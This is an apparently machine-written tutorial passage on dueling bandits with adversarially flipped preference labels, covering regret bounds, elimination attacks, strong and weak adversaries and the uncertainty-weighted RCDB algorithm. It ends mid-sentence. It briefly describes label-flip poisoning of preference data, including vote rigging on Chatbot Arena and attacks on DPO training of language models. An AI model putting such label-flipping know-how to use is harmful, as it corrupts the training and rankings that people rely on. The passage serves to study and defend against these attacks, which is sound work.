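# Online learning from human preferences with adversarial labels: what it is worth to know how many labels are corrupted

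## Learning from pairwise choices when some answers are false

In a dueling bandit problem, a system repeatedly picks two options, shows them to someone, and learns only which one that person preferred. "Bandit" is gamblers' slang for a slot machine, and a gambler facing a row of machines has to waste money on bad ones to find the good one. In an ordinary bandit problem, the system gets a numerical payoff from every pull. Yue, Broder and colleagues set out the dueling version in *The K-armed dueling bandits problem* (2012), partly with search engines in mind. Nobody can say how many points a page of results is worth, but clicks can show which of two rankings a user likes better.

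Arena (2026), a site where visitors vote for the better of two AI models' answers, reports more than 82 million votes. Some voters may have reasons to lie. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes from the same site, then called Chatbot Arena, and found that a few hundred rigged votes could raise a chosen model's rank.

The theory of corrupted dueling bandits concerns how well a learner can choose when an adversary flips up to C of the answers, and how much knowing C helps.

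### A million choices between two films

Suppose a film service makes 1,000,000 comparisons (T = 1,000,000) and describes each film, for a given viewer, by 10 numbers (d = 10). Somebody who wants certain films promoted has found a way to tamper with the answers. Films suit the problem because, as Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, points out, a viewer may readily prefer one film to another and still struggle to give either a score. Each round runs as follows:

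1. The service sees the situation x: who is watching, and which films are on offer.
2. It picks two films, a and b, and shows them.
3. The viewer prefers one of them. This answer is the true label.
4. The adversary either leaves the label alone or flips it.
5. The service records the observed label, with no sign of whether it is the true one.

The corruption count C is an upper limit on the number of labels flipped in step 4 over the million rounds. What the adversary knows at that step matters a great deal. A strong adversary sees the pair and the true label before deciding whether to flip, while a weak one must decide before the learner draws its choice. For now, we assume the adversary sees everything.

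Because each round comes with a situation, this is a contextual dueling bandit. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, and most work since, assume that values are linear in the features:

r(x, a) = θ\* · φ(x, a)

Here φ(x, a) is the list of ten features and θ\* is a list of ten weights that the learner does not know. The assumption is strong, but it means the service has to learn only ten weights instead of a separate value for every film in the catalogue. An answer about two films therefore gives information about every film that shares their features, so the error from a false answer also spreads to all of them.

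Values turn into answers through a link function σ:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

The usual choice is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two equally good films split viewers 50–50. A gap of 0.4 in value gives the better film about 60% of the choices, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

The sigmoid flattens out at both ends, so large gaps in value are hard to tell apart. With a gap of 5 the better film wins 99.3% of the time, and with a gap of 6 it wins 99.8%. A learner can distinguish these two cases only by how often the worse film wins, which is rare, so most answers provide almost no information. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect saturation. The standard way to account for it is a constant κ, the smallest slope of the link function on the relevant range, though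 Zhang and colleagues use κ for the inverse of this slope. If values lie between −B and B, the smallest slope of the sigmoid is 1/(2 + e^(−2B) + e^(2B)) (Di, He and Gu, 2024, *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*). This is about 0.1 for B = 1 and about 0.0025 for B = 3, which makes a guarantee with 1/κ in it about forty times weaker.

### Regret

The score for the whole run is regret, the total value lost by not choosing the best option both times:

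Regret(T) = Σ [2r(best) − r(a) − r(b)], summed over all T rounds

If the best film on offer has value 0.9 and the service shows films worth 0.9 and 0.5, the regret for that round is 0.4. Barring ties, a round has zero regret only when the service compares the best film with itself, which teaches it nothing. The service therefore has to incur some regret to learn, and the challenge is to keep it small. Some papers, including Saha and Gopalan's and Oh's, average over the two options instead of adding, which halves the regret but doesn't change its growth rate.

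Regret is always calculated from the true values. A flipped label therefore adds no regret in the round where it occurs, since the viewer saw the same two films either way. It increases regret only through its effect on the learner's later choices.

With values between −1 and 1, the regret from one round is at most 4. A service that picks films at random has the same average regret per round however long it runs, so its total regret grows in proportion to T. If total regret grows like √T instead, the learner still makes mistakes, but they become rarer or smaller, and the average regret per round goes to zero. A typical guarantee is d√T, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the example this is 10,000, or 0.01 per round, and after 100 million rounds the average would fall to 0.001.

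No learner can do much better than this. Saha and Gopalan proved that regret of order √(dT), about 3,200 in the example, is unavoidable even when no labels are corrupted. In *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (2022), Bengs and colleagues proved the same lower bound for "weak" regret, a more lenient measure that counts only the shortfall of the better of the two options shown.

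### Optimism, and what the radius covers

The standard way to get √T regret is optimism: treat an option as good until the data rule that out.

The learner first finds the weights that best explain the answers so far. It also tracks which directions in the ten-dimensional feature space its comparisons have tested. For example, if it has often compared long films with short ones but never an old film with a new one, it can estimate the weight on length well but has almost no information about the weight on age. It then computes a confidence radius β. With high probability, the true weights lie within β of the estimate, using a distance that depends on the data so far and counts errors more heavily along well-tested directions. The estimated gap between two films is therefore off by at most β times an uncertainty that is small for pairs that resemble many earlier pairs and large for unfamiliar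 ones.

Di and colleagues' learner chooses the pair that maximizes estimated value plus β times the uncertainty of the comparison. Saha and Gopalan use a slightly different rule, in which the learner keeps every option that could still beat all the others if each estimate were as favorable to that option as its uncertainty allows, then plays the most uncertain pair among them.

Saha and Gopalan's proof shows why this works. The regret in each round is at most about β times the uncertainty of the pair that the learner picked. Whenever the learner picks an uncertain pair, the answer reduces the uncertainty in that direction. There are only d = 10 directions, so the uncertainties summed over all T rounds are of order √(dT). The radius β is of order √d/κ, so the total regret is of order d√T/κ, up to logarithms.

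The argument requires the true weights to lie within β of the estimate. If they lie further away, the learner wrongly rules them out and can be confident in a wrong answer. In the classical analysis, β allows for the chance that the honest viewers asked were unrepresentative, but not for flipped labels.

### Thirty-seven flips

An example with two films shows what goes wrong. Suppose film A wins 60% of honest comparisons against film B, which under the sigmoid means a value gap of 0.405. The example ignores features and uses the kind of learner that Yue and colleagues analysed. After t comparisons, the learner puts an interval of radius √(log(1/δ)/t) around the share that A has won, with δ = 1/(TK²), where T is the number of rounds and K is the number of options. Once the interval excludes one half, the learner permanently drops the losing film. For a million rounds and two films, log(1/δ)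 is 15.2.

When all the answers are honest, A's share settles near 0.6. The radius falls below 0.1 after roughly 1,520 comparisons, and the learner drops B. From then on it shows A against A, which adds no regret, so the total regret is about 620.

Now suppose the adversary flips every answer that favours A, starting from the first round. After 61 comparisons, A's observed share is zero and the radius has just fallen below one half, so the learner drops A. About 37 of those 61 viewers preferred A, so the adversary has made about 37 flips and can now stop. The learner shows B against B for the remaining 999,939 rounds and loses 0.81 in each. The false labels make up less than 0.004% of the data but cause a total regret of about 811,000.

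More data would not help this learner, because it never asks about A again. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) identified this weakness in ordinary bandits in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, the paper that began the study of corrupted bandits. Their motivating cases were click fraud and fake reviews. They showed that an adversary can make an elimination algorithm discard the best option by corrupting on the order of log T early steps. Optimistic algorithms never formally discard an option, but Lykouris and colleagues consider them vulnerable too, because they also base most of their decisions on a few early observations.

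### Disagreement is not corruption

In the honest version of the example, 40% of viewers chose the worse film, and this did not hinder the learner. The link function allows for such answers, since people disagree with each other and with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart, and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the pattern fits a link function, in which answers get closer to a coin toss as the gap between the options shrinks.

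Even experts often disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time on average. Disagreement at this rate can occur without any false labels, so it doesn't show that 29% of the labels are corrupt. If every pair had the same value gap and the experts answered independently, they would agree 71.4% of the time when each picked the better report about 83% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.6 on the sigmoid scale.

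Honest disagreement is harmless in the long run because it averages out. Saha and Gopalan write each label as the probability σ(r(a) − r(b)) plus an error that averages zero. Over 10,000 comparisons of A with B, these errors typically shift A's total number of wins by about 50 either way. Their sum grows like √t, and the radius allows for it. An adversary's flips all push in the same direction and target the comparisons where they do the most damage. Random flips do less damage. If a faulty button reversed a random 10% of all answers, A's share of wins would drop from 60% to 58%, and the learner would still find the better film, but a little later.

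Wrong answers can harm a learner even when nobody intends them to. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies sources of feedback whose preference probabilities deviate persistently from the ideal ones, for instance annotators who put more weight on style than they should. It measures the total deviation ω over all T rounds. A learner that accounts for this deviation can keep the extra regret to order ω, but the paper constructs a case in which a learner that treats the same answers as honest suffers regret of order ω√T. For a total deviation of 100 over a million rounds, that is 100,000 instead of 100, constants aside. Errors do this kind of damage when they don't average out around the model, whether they come from bias or fraud.

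### What a bound on C could buy

For two films, Lykouris and colleagues use a simple repair. If the adversary can flip at most C answers, it can move the observed share after n comparisons by at most C/n, so the learner adds C/n to its radius. With C = 37 and the same attack, the radius after 61 comparisons is about 1.1, far too wide to drop either film. The effect of the 37 flips shrinks as honest answers accumulate, and the learner settles on A after about 2,800 comparisons, with a regret of about 1,100 compared with 811,000 without the repair.

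With the wider radius, the learner needs more comparisons whether or not anyone attacks. When the bound is 37 flips and no labels are actually flipped, it needs about 2,200 comparisons to settle on A, while the unprotected learner needed 1,520. A bound of 37,000 would require far more. Setting the bound too low is worse, because the radius is then invalid again and the guarantee no longer holds.

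Other defences also rely on a known limit on the number of flipped labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) protects a method that trains language models on a fixed set of comparisons. The defender does not know which labels the attacker flipped, but does have an upper limit on how many. In practice, attackers do not disclose this limit. With ten features and a whole catalogue of films, can the film service keep its √T regret if it knows that at most C labels are flipped, and what does it lose if it does not know C?

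## Deciding what the adversary can see and how its flips are counted

The answer depends on what C counts, which varies among researchers. Suppose the service has 100 films and somebody wants the best one to lose every comparison. Honest viewers prefer that film to each of the others about 60% of the time. In 50 of 1,000 rounds, the service compares it with another film.

If C counts only flipped labels that the service received, it is about 30, because the film would have won about 30 of those 50 comparisons. If the adversary must prepare its false answers before it knows which films will appear, it has to tamper in every round. C is then 1,000 if each round counts once, or about 59,400 if every prepared reversal counts, since the film would have won about 59 of its 99 possible comparisons in each round. The service receives the same labels in all three cases. A guarantee against tampering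 in 1,000 rounds, counted this way, does not cover 1,000 flips among the labels received, which could do far more damage.

### Before or after the learner chooses

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, compare two orders of play in an ordinary bandit with numerical payoffs. In the "attack" model, the learner picks an option, and the adversary sees the choice and its payoff, then decides what number to report. In the "corruption" model, the adversary sees what every option would pay in this round and everything the learner did earlier, then makes its changes. The learner chooses after that, possibly at random.

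The attacker is a strong adversary and the corrupter is a weak one, but terminology varies. Wang and colleagues call the corrupter "medium" and reserve "weak" for an adversary that does not react to the run at all. Oh distinguishes action-dependent from action-independent corruption, and *Dueling Bandit* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes post-action from pre-action attacks.

A strong adversary can wait to see which option the learner picks before deciding whether to corrupt the payoff. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attacker that lowers the payoff only when the learner tries the best option. A learner misled by this soon stops trying that option, so the total corruption can be as small as order log T. A weak adversary doesn't know which option the learner will pick, so it would have to lower the best option's payoff in all T rounds.

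Lyu and colleagues prove a similar result for RUCB, a standard dueling bandit algorithm. Their attacker picks a target option and flips labels only in comparisons that include it, as needed to make the target win more than half the time. The attacker doesn't need to know people's true preferences. With K options and T rounds, about K log T flips make the learner choose the target in all but about K² log T rounds. For 100 films and a million rounds, K log T is about 1,400, ignoring constant factors.

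Random choices protect a learner against a weak adversary, one that must act before it sees them. In *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021), the learner draws one of the two options at random, so the adversary can't corrupt only the comparison that is about to happen. This does not help against an adversary that acts after the draw.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) explains that randomness can even make a strong adversary more effective. Many randomized learners give extra weight to rare observations. If a learner picks an option 1% of the time, it multiplies that option's observed payoff by 100 to keep its estimate right on average. A strong adversary can wait until the learner picks that option, so each unit of corruption is multiplied by 100 too. A weak adversary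 that falsifies the payoff in advance gets this extra weight in only one round out of 100, so on average it gains nothing from it.

If the learner does not randomize, however, a weak adversary can often do as much damage as a strong one, because anyone who knows the algorithm and the past labels can work out the next choice. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) proves that deterministic learners get no benefit from facing a weak adversary in linear bandits, where payoffs are linear in known features. Di and colleagues' learner is deterministic except for ties. A weak adversary can also carry out the 37-flip attack described earlier, because with only two films it knows which comparison is coming.

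That attack requires the adversary to see the true label. If it had to reverse answers blindly, it could flip all of them and make A win 40% of comparisons instead of 60%, but the learner would then take about 1,520 comparisons to drop A, and the adversary would have to flip every one. Weak adversaries usually see the true label. Agarwal and colleagues' adversary sees the outcome of every possible comparison in the round, but not which one the learner will make.

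In a dueling bandit, a strong adversary can also wait for pairs in which one option almost always wins. For these pairs, the win probability is close to 0 or 1 and barely changes with the gap between the options, so a few flips can greatly change the estimated gap.

### Size or number of changes

When payoffs are numbers, C usually measures the total size of the changes. Lowering 1,000 ratings by 0.01 each adds 10 to C, even though it corrupts 1,000 rounds. Other papers count the corrupted rounds instead. Di and colleagues point out that the two measures coincide for preference labels. A label is either 0 or 1, so a flip always changes it by exactly 1.

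Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, use a third measure, the change in an option's expected payoff. Applied to preference labels, it would give a lower total when errors partly cancel out. For example, over 10,000 comparisons with an honest split of 60–40, the faulty button that reverses a random 10% of answers flips about 1,000 labels but lowers the better film's expected share only from 60% to 58%. The corruption is 1,000 if we count flips and 200 if we measure the loss in expected wins. For two equally good films, the figures would be 1,000 and zero. Counting flips therefore overstates the harm from random errors, but it has the advantage that someone could in principle check the count label by label.

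Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues compare five measures of corruption from earlier work on linear bandits. One multiplies the largest change in any round by the number of rounds, T, which makes sense if the model is slightly wrong in every round but much less sense for a brief attack. If an adversary changes the payoff by 1 in each of 37 rounds out of a million, the total change is 37, but this measure gives 1,000,000. Two regret bounds that are both "linear in the corruption" can therefore differ enormously for the same attack if they measure corruption differently.

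Papers on numerical payoffs also differ on whether regret should include the corrupted payoffs. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fake clicks on advertisements, which may or may not count as a benefit, depending on the application. Including the corrupted payoffs changes regret by at most order C. The question doesn't arise for the film service, because flipped labels don't enter its regret directly.

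### The chosen pair or the whole table

In Agarwal and colleagues' model, each round begins with a full table of results, one for every possible pair. The adversary can reverse any of them before the learner picks a pair, and C is the total number of reversals. The opening example reached 59,400 by this count. Lykouris and colleagues, working with ordinary bandits, count only the largest change to any option in each round. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) does the same. Under this rule, falsifying fifty results in one round adds no more to the total than falsifying one.

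Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee depends only on reversals that involve the best option, so their count is less pessimistic than it looks. An adversary can reverse any of the results among the other 99 films without weakening the guarantee. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, later improved the guarantee by running two ordinary bandit algorithms, each of which draws one side of the comparison at random.

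Di and colleagues object that adversaries in practice often see which pair the learner has selected and use that to decide whether to flip the label. They therefore count only flips on the selected pair.

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues show that the adversary's timing and the scope of the count are two ways of describing the same thing. A strong adversary's actions could be written down before the learner chooses, as a list of instructions such as "if the service shows films A and B, reverse the answer; if it shows A and D, leave it alone." A weak adversary could write the same list. The strong adversary's count includes only the change to the pair the learner picks, whereas the weak adversary's count includes the largest change on the list, whichever pair the learner picks.

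The count on chosen pairs is never higher than the other counts for the same tampering. A guarantee against C flips by a strong adversary also holds against a weak adversary with the same budget, but the reverse is not true.

### What seeing the choice is worth

Strong guarantees cover both cases, but their regret bounds are looser. For ordinary bandits with K options and a known budget C, Wang and colleagues show that attack adds regret of order KC, compared with order C under corruption.

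Their proof that KC is unavoidable uses a simple bandit. Suppose one of 20 options always gives a reward of 0.5 and the others give nothing. A strong adversary with a budget of 50 changes the 0.5 to zero whenever the learner picks the good option, which it can do 100 times. In the first 1,000 rounds, the learner can try at most half of the options more than 100 times each. If the good option is among the rest, the learner has seen only zeros and has missed the reward in at least 900 rounds, for a regret of at least 450. That is roughly half of K × C, and knowing the budget would not have helped the learner.

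If the learner chooses at random, a weak adversary has to falsify the good option's label in every round. Its budget runs out after 100 rounds, by which time the learner has lost about 50. After that, the learner identifies the good option the first time it tries it.

In linear bandits, the number of features, d, matters instead of the number of options. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the unavoidable extra regret is of order dC against a strong adversary and √d × C against a weak one. With ten features, these are 10C and about 3.2C. Their result for weak adversaries assumes the same options are available in every round. When the paper appeared, it was not known whether a learner could do as well when the options change between rounds, as the films on offer do.

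The gap is much larger when the budget is unknown. Wang and colleagues show that a learner with clean regret of order √T then has extra regret of order C² under attack, compared with order C under corruption. An attacker only needs a budget about as large as the learner's clean regret to keep it from finding the best option. Over a million rounds, an attack budget of about 1,000 can be enough to make regret grow in proportion to T, whereas under corruption the adversary would need a budget of order one million.

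### What the main papers assume

| Paper | Adversary acts | What C measures | Which changes count | Must C be supplied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | before the choice | size of payoff changes | largest in each round | one version yes, one no |
| Gupta and colleagues | before | size of payoff changes | largest in each round | no |
| Bogunovic and colleagues | after | size of payoff changes | chosen option | one version yes, one no |
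| Agarwal and colleagues | before | flipped labels | whole table | no |
| Saha and Gaillard | before | flipped labels | whole table | no |
| Wang and colleagues | after | size of payoff changes | chosen option | some versions yes, some no |
| Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues | either | size of payoff changes | chosen option, or largest in each round | yes |
| Di and colleagues | after | flipped labels | chosen pair | yes, or a tolerance level |
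| Lyu and colleagues | after | flipped labels | chosen pair | yes |
| Liu, Wang and Fang | before | change in expected payoff | largest in each round | no |
| Oh | after | flipped labels | chosen pair | yes |
| Di and Gu | after | size of payoff changes | chosen option | yes |

Most of the learners that are not given C face a weak adversary. Bogunovic et al. and Wang et al. also give versions for a strong adversary with an unknown budget, but with weaker guarantees.

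Summaries of the order of play can be misleading, so it helps to check each paper. Di and colleagues describe Lykouris and colleagues' adversary as acting after the learner chooses, but Di and Gu, two of the same researchers, later describe it as acting before.

### Viewers, scripts and altered files

A viewer who lies about which of two films they prefer has seen the pair and knows their true preference, so the strong model fits, and C is the number of false answers to questions the service asked. However, the model gives such a viewer too much power. It lets one adversary choose freely among a million labels, whereas a viewer can falsify only their own answers and probably knows little about the service's current estimates. The guarantee still holds, but it may be more conservative than necessary.

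A script that votes in bulk could fit either model. It behaves like Lyu and colleagues' attacker if it reads the question and acts only when a particular film appears, but it is closer to the weak model if it clicks at a fixed rate without reading anything.

A script adds votes and doesn't flip them, but we can still bound C by the number of votes it casts if we compare each one with the answer an honest viewer would have given. Suppose a script casts 1% of a million votes, so C is at most 10,000. If it votes blindly, the extra regret is of order C, which is small next to the largest possible regret of 4 million. If it reads the questions and the service doesn't know C, the C² term is 100 million, so the guarantee is useless. The number of false votes is the same in both cases, so the service would need to find out what the script can see.

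When someone has altered a data set in advance, how to count the flips depends on how the learner uses the data. If it trains on every comparison, as in the language-model method that Yang and colleagues protect, it makes no choices for an adversary to observe, so timing is irrelevant and C is the number of flipped labels in the data set. If it picks pairs one at a time and looks up their labels, it may never read some of the flipped ones, so counting them all exaggerates the threat.

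There is an exception if the learner is deterministic and the adversary has a copy of it. The adversary can then simulate the whole run and flip labels on exactly the comparisons the learner will choose, so the strong model is the right one to use even though the adversary never sees those choices live.

The film service can't rule out viewers or scripts that read the question before answering, so it should assume a strong adversary and define C as the number of flipped labels on the pairs it shows.

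## Using a known bound on the number of flips

If the film service knows that at most C labels are false, it can keep its total regret to order d√T + dC, ignoring constants, logarithms and the slope of the link function. With d = 10 features, T = 1,000,000 rounds and C = 1,000 flips, the learning term is 10,000 and the flips add another 10,000. A bound like this is called additive because C appears in its own term and does not multiply √T.

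A learner that knows C can widen its confidence intervals or give less weight to the answers that could mislead it most. Wider intervals are enough when there are few options and no features, but the film service needs to weight the answers.

### Wider intervals

The repair for two films described earlier added C/n to the radius after n comparisons. Wang and colleagues analyse the same repair for ordinary bandits with K options and payoffs between 0 and 1. Their algorithm is SE-WR, short for successive elimination with wide confidence radius. The learner tries every remaining option once, updates the averages, and drops any option whose average is more than two radii below the highest. After N tries of an option, the radius is

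√(log(2/δ)/N) + C/N

The first part allows for chance, and the second for an adversary that has used all its flips on this one option. The algorithm replaces log(2/δ) with log(2KT/δ) so that the guarantee holds for all options and rounds at once.

Suppose an option is worse than the best one by Δ. The learner is sure to drop it once each part of the radius has fallen to Δ/8. The chance part falls that far after 64 log(2KT/δ)/Δ² tries, and the part that allows for flips does so after 8C/Δ tries. Each try adds Δ to the regret, so allowing for flips adds at most about 8C per option, or order KC over K options. This bound doesn't depend on the gap, because a smaller gap takes more tries to detect but each try adds less regret. Lykouris and colleagues' earlier analysis of the same method gave C/Δ per option, which, ignoring constants, is a hundred times as much when Δ is 0.01.

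The chance part of the regret is still about log T/Δ per option, which is large when options are nearly tied. A variant, SE-WR-Stop, doesn't keep trying to separate near-ties. After a preset number of tries, it stops eliminating options and spreads the remaining rounds over the ones left, all of which are then close to the best. Its regret is of order √(KT log T) + KC, whatever the gaps. With 100 options, a million rounds and C = 1,000, the two terms are about 37,000 and 100,000. The earlier example of an adversary hiding the only good option shows that no learner can avoid the KC term.

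For a catalogue of 10,000 films, KC would be 10 million, which is more than the 1 million that a learner with payoffs between 0 and 1 could lose in a million rounds. Elimination also has to try the same options repeatedly, but the films on offer change from round to round and their value depends on who is watching. Bogunovic and colleagues' elimination method uses features, so flips add d^1.5 × C to its loss instead of KC, but it too needs a fixed and finite list of options.

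### Why a wider radius is not enough with features

With features, the natural counterpart is to enlarge the confidence radius β by the largest error that C flips could cause. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) explains why this leads to high regret. Earlier learners assumed that every flip could do as much damage as a flip on a pair about which nothing is known, which adds a term of order C to β. Because β multiplies the uncertainty in every round, and the uncertainties add up to about √(dT) over the run, the extra regret is C√(dT). For 1,000 flips in a million rounds, this is 3.2 million, while the worst possible regret is 4 million.

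That assumption is too pessimistic. Uncertainty shrinks as answers come in, so C flips can't all fall on unfamiliar pairs. For a learner that counts all answers equally, a flip shifts the estimate by at most the remaining uncertainty about its pair. The squares of these uncertainties, over all the rounds so far, add up to at most d. Any C of the uncertainties therefore add up to at most √(Cd), which they reach when each equals √(d/C). Adding √(Cd) instead of C to β reduces the extra regret to √(Cd) × √(dT) = d√(CT), or about 316,000.

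Even this is an overestimate, because it assumes that the flips can all push the estimate in one direction while also being spread over all ten directions, which is impossible. When payoffs are linear, fitting ten weights to a list of answers projects the list onto the patterns that ten weights can produce, and a projection never increases the Euclidean length of the list of errors. A list with an error of size 1 in C places has length √C, so an allowance of √C for the flips is enough. The extra regret is then √(dCT), or 100,000.

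Further refinement of this kind can't close the gap. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) shows that a straightforward extension of the standard optimistic learner can suffer regret of order √(CT) from C corrupted rounds, so the flips still multiply the term that grows with T. Here that regret is about 32,000. The table gives the extra regret from 1,000 flips with d = 10, ignoring constants, logarithms and the slope of the link function.

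| How the learner allows for flips | Extra regret | After 1 million rounds | After 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds C to β | C√(dT) | 3,200,000 | 32,000,000 |
| adds √(Cd) to β | d√(CT) | 316,000 | 3,160,000 |
| adds √C to β | √(dCT) | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| weights answers by uncertainty | dC | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A wider radius makes the learner explore more for the rest of the run, so the regret from the same 1,000 flips grows with the length of the run, whereas with weights it stays constant. After a million rounds, the weighted learner's total regret is about 20,000, including 10,000 for learning. The simpler analysis of the unweighted learner gives 316,000 from the flips alone. The tighter analysis reduces the advantage of weighting to a factor of about five. With fewer than about ten flips, weighting has hardly any advantage, because √(dCT) is then no larger than the clean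 regret.

### Weighting answers by uncertainty

He and colleagues introduced uncertainty weights for linear bandits. Di and colleagues adapted them to preferences in the algorithm RCDB (robust contextual dueling bandits). Oh has since used similar weights for duels in which some labels are false and others arrive late, and a single budget covers both problems.

Write φ for the difference between the feature lists of the two films in a comparison, and o for the observed label, which is 1 if the first film won and 0 if it lost. In each round t, RCDB does the following:

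1. It updates a matrix that records how much evidence it has in each direction: M = λI + κ Σ wᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ, summed over past rounds.
2. It estimates the weights on the ten features by solving λθ + Σ wᵢ[σ(φᵢ·θ) − oᵢ]φᵢ = 0.
3. It sees who is watching and which films are on offer.
4. It picks the pair (a, b) with the highest value of r̂(a) + r̂(b) + βu(a, b), where r̂ is a film's estimated value and u(a, b) = √(φᵀM⁻¹φ) is the uncertainty about the pair.
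5. It shows the pair and records the label, which the adversary may have flipped.
6. It gives this answer the weight w = min{1, α/u}, using the uncertainty from step 4.

When the link is the sigmoid, the equation in step 2 is ordinary logistic regression apart from the weights w. The bracket is the difference between the predicted probability that the first film wins and the observed outcome. Each answer pulls the estimate towards values that predict that answer better, with a strength proportional to its weight. The λθ term keeps the estimate near zero until there is enough data.

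The weights depend on a threshold α. An answer about a pair whose uncertainty is at most α gets weight 1, and an answer about a pair whose uncertainty is 10α gets weight 1/10. If α is large enough, every weight is 1 and RCDB becomes an ordinary optimistic learner.

Suppose, for example, that the service only compares films that differ by 1 in a single feature. With λ = 1, the uncertainty about such a pair starts at 1. The right α for 1,000 flips is about 0.0098, as calculated below, so the first answer counts for about a hundredth of a full answer. The 37 flips that ruined the simple learner in the earlier example would together count for less than half of a full answer.

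Honest answers about the same pair lose just as much weight as false ones, because RCDB sets the weight by how familiar the pair is, whatever the answer. It does not identify which labels are false, and even an implausible answer keeps its full weight if the pair is familiar. In the single-feature example, the service needs about 198,000 comparisons before it gives new answers full weight. With a bound of 100 flips, it would need only about 1,800.

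The pair-selection rule in step 4 limits the regret in each round. Let a\* be the best film on offer. Since the learner preferred (a, b) to both (a\*, b) and (a, a\*), we know that

r̂(a\*) − r̂(a) + βu(a\*, b) ≤ βu(a, b)

r̂(a\*) − r̂(b) + βu(a\*, a) ≤ βu(a, b)

The regret in a round is the true gap between a\* and a plus the true gap between a\* and b. If the true weights lie within β of the estimate, each true gap is at most the estimated gap plus β times the uncertainty about that pair. These two upper limits add up to the sum of the two left-hand sides above, so the regret is at most 2βu(a, b).

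### Why one flip moves the estimate by at most α

The argument above fails if flips move the estimate so far that the true weights fall outside the radius, so the proof has to limit how far C flips can move it. Reversing label i among the answers up to round t, with the pairs and their weights fixed, changes the observed label by exactly 1. The left-hand side of the equation in step 2 then changes by wᵢφᵢ, and θ has to change for the equation to hold again.

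How far it moves depends on how strongly the equation responds to a change in θ. The slope of the link is at least κ everywhere on the relevant range, so the equation responds at least as strongly as the matrix M does. Measured in the distance that M defines, θ therefore moves by at most wᵢ√(φᵢᵀM⁻¹φᵢ). Since M only ever gains evidence, the uncertainty about a pair never rises, and the square root is no larger than the uncertainty uᵢ at the time of the comparison. By the choice of weights, wᵢuᵢ is at most α. Hence

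shift from one flip ≤ wᵢ√(φᵢᵀM⁻¹φᵢ) ≤ wᵢuᵢ ≤ α

and C flips move the estimate by at most αC. A flip can also change which pairs the learner picks later, but the inequality holds for any sequence of pairs, so an adversary gains nothing against this limit by steering the learner.

The full radius is

β = √λ·B + αC + √(d log((1 + 2T/λ)/δ)/κ)

where B limits the length of the true list of weights θ\*. The first term covers the pull towards zero, the second the flips, and the third the honest disagreement between viewers. The third term remains valid because RCDB sets each weight from the pair alone, so the honest errors still average zero after weighting.

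Di and colleagues set α = √d/(C√κ). This makes αC equal to √(d/κ), which does not depend on C and is no larger than the allowance for honest disagreement. The radius is therefore the same whether the bound C is ten flips or 10,000. A larger C instead lowers the threshold α, which makes the learner slower to rely on its answers.

### Adding up the regret

The remaining step is to sum 2βu over all the rounds. To do this, Di and colleagues treat the rounds with full weight separately from the rest, as He and colleagues did earlier.

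In rounds with weight 1, the learner gains as much from each answer as it would without an adversary, so the uncertainties add up to order √(dT/κ) as usual. Multiplying this sum by β, which is of order √(d/κ), gives d√T/κ.

In the other rounds the weight is w = α/u, so u = wu²/α. The quantity κwu² measures how much the answer adds to M relative to what M already contains, and the sum of these additions is of order d, up to a logarithm, however many rounds there are. The uncertainties in these rounds therefore add up to about d/(ακ), without any factor of √T. Multiplying by β, which is about Cα, gives about dC/κ.

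The total regret is of order (d√T + dC)/κ, up to logarithmic factors. For C up to about √T, which is 1,000 in the film example, the flips do not change the order of the regret. For larger C, the average regret per round still goes to zero as long as C grows more slowly than T. The guarantee holds only if C is an upper limit on the number of flips.

Setting the bound too high also weakens the guarantee, as in the example with two films. Allowing for 10,000 flips adds 100,000 to the guarantee, ignoring κ, even if nobody flips a label.

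### The radius in numbers

Suppose B = 1, so that values lie between −1 and 1, and let δ = 0.05, so that the guarantee holds with 95% probability. The smallest slope of the sigmoid is then κ ≈ 0.105. With d = 10, T = 1,000,000, C = 1,000 and λ = 1/B² = 1:

- α = √10/(1,000 × √0.105) ≈ 0.0098
- the allowance for flips, αC, is about 9.8
- the allowance for honest disagreement is about 40.8
- β ≈ 1 + 9.8 + 40.8 ≈ 52

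Without any flips the radius would be about 42, so protecting against 1,000 flips widens it by only 23%. Assuming the worst about every flip would instead add as much as 2,000 to the radius.

The radius is modest, but the guarantee that follows from it is very loose. With its constants, Di and colleagues' proof gives

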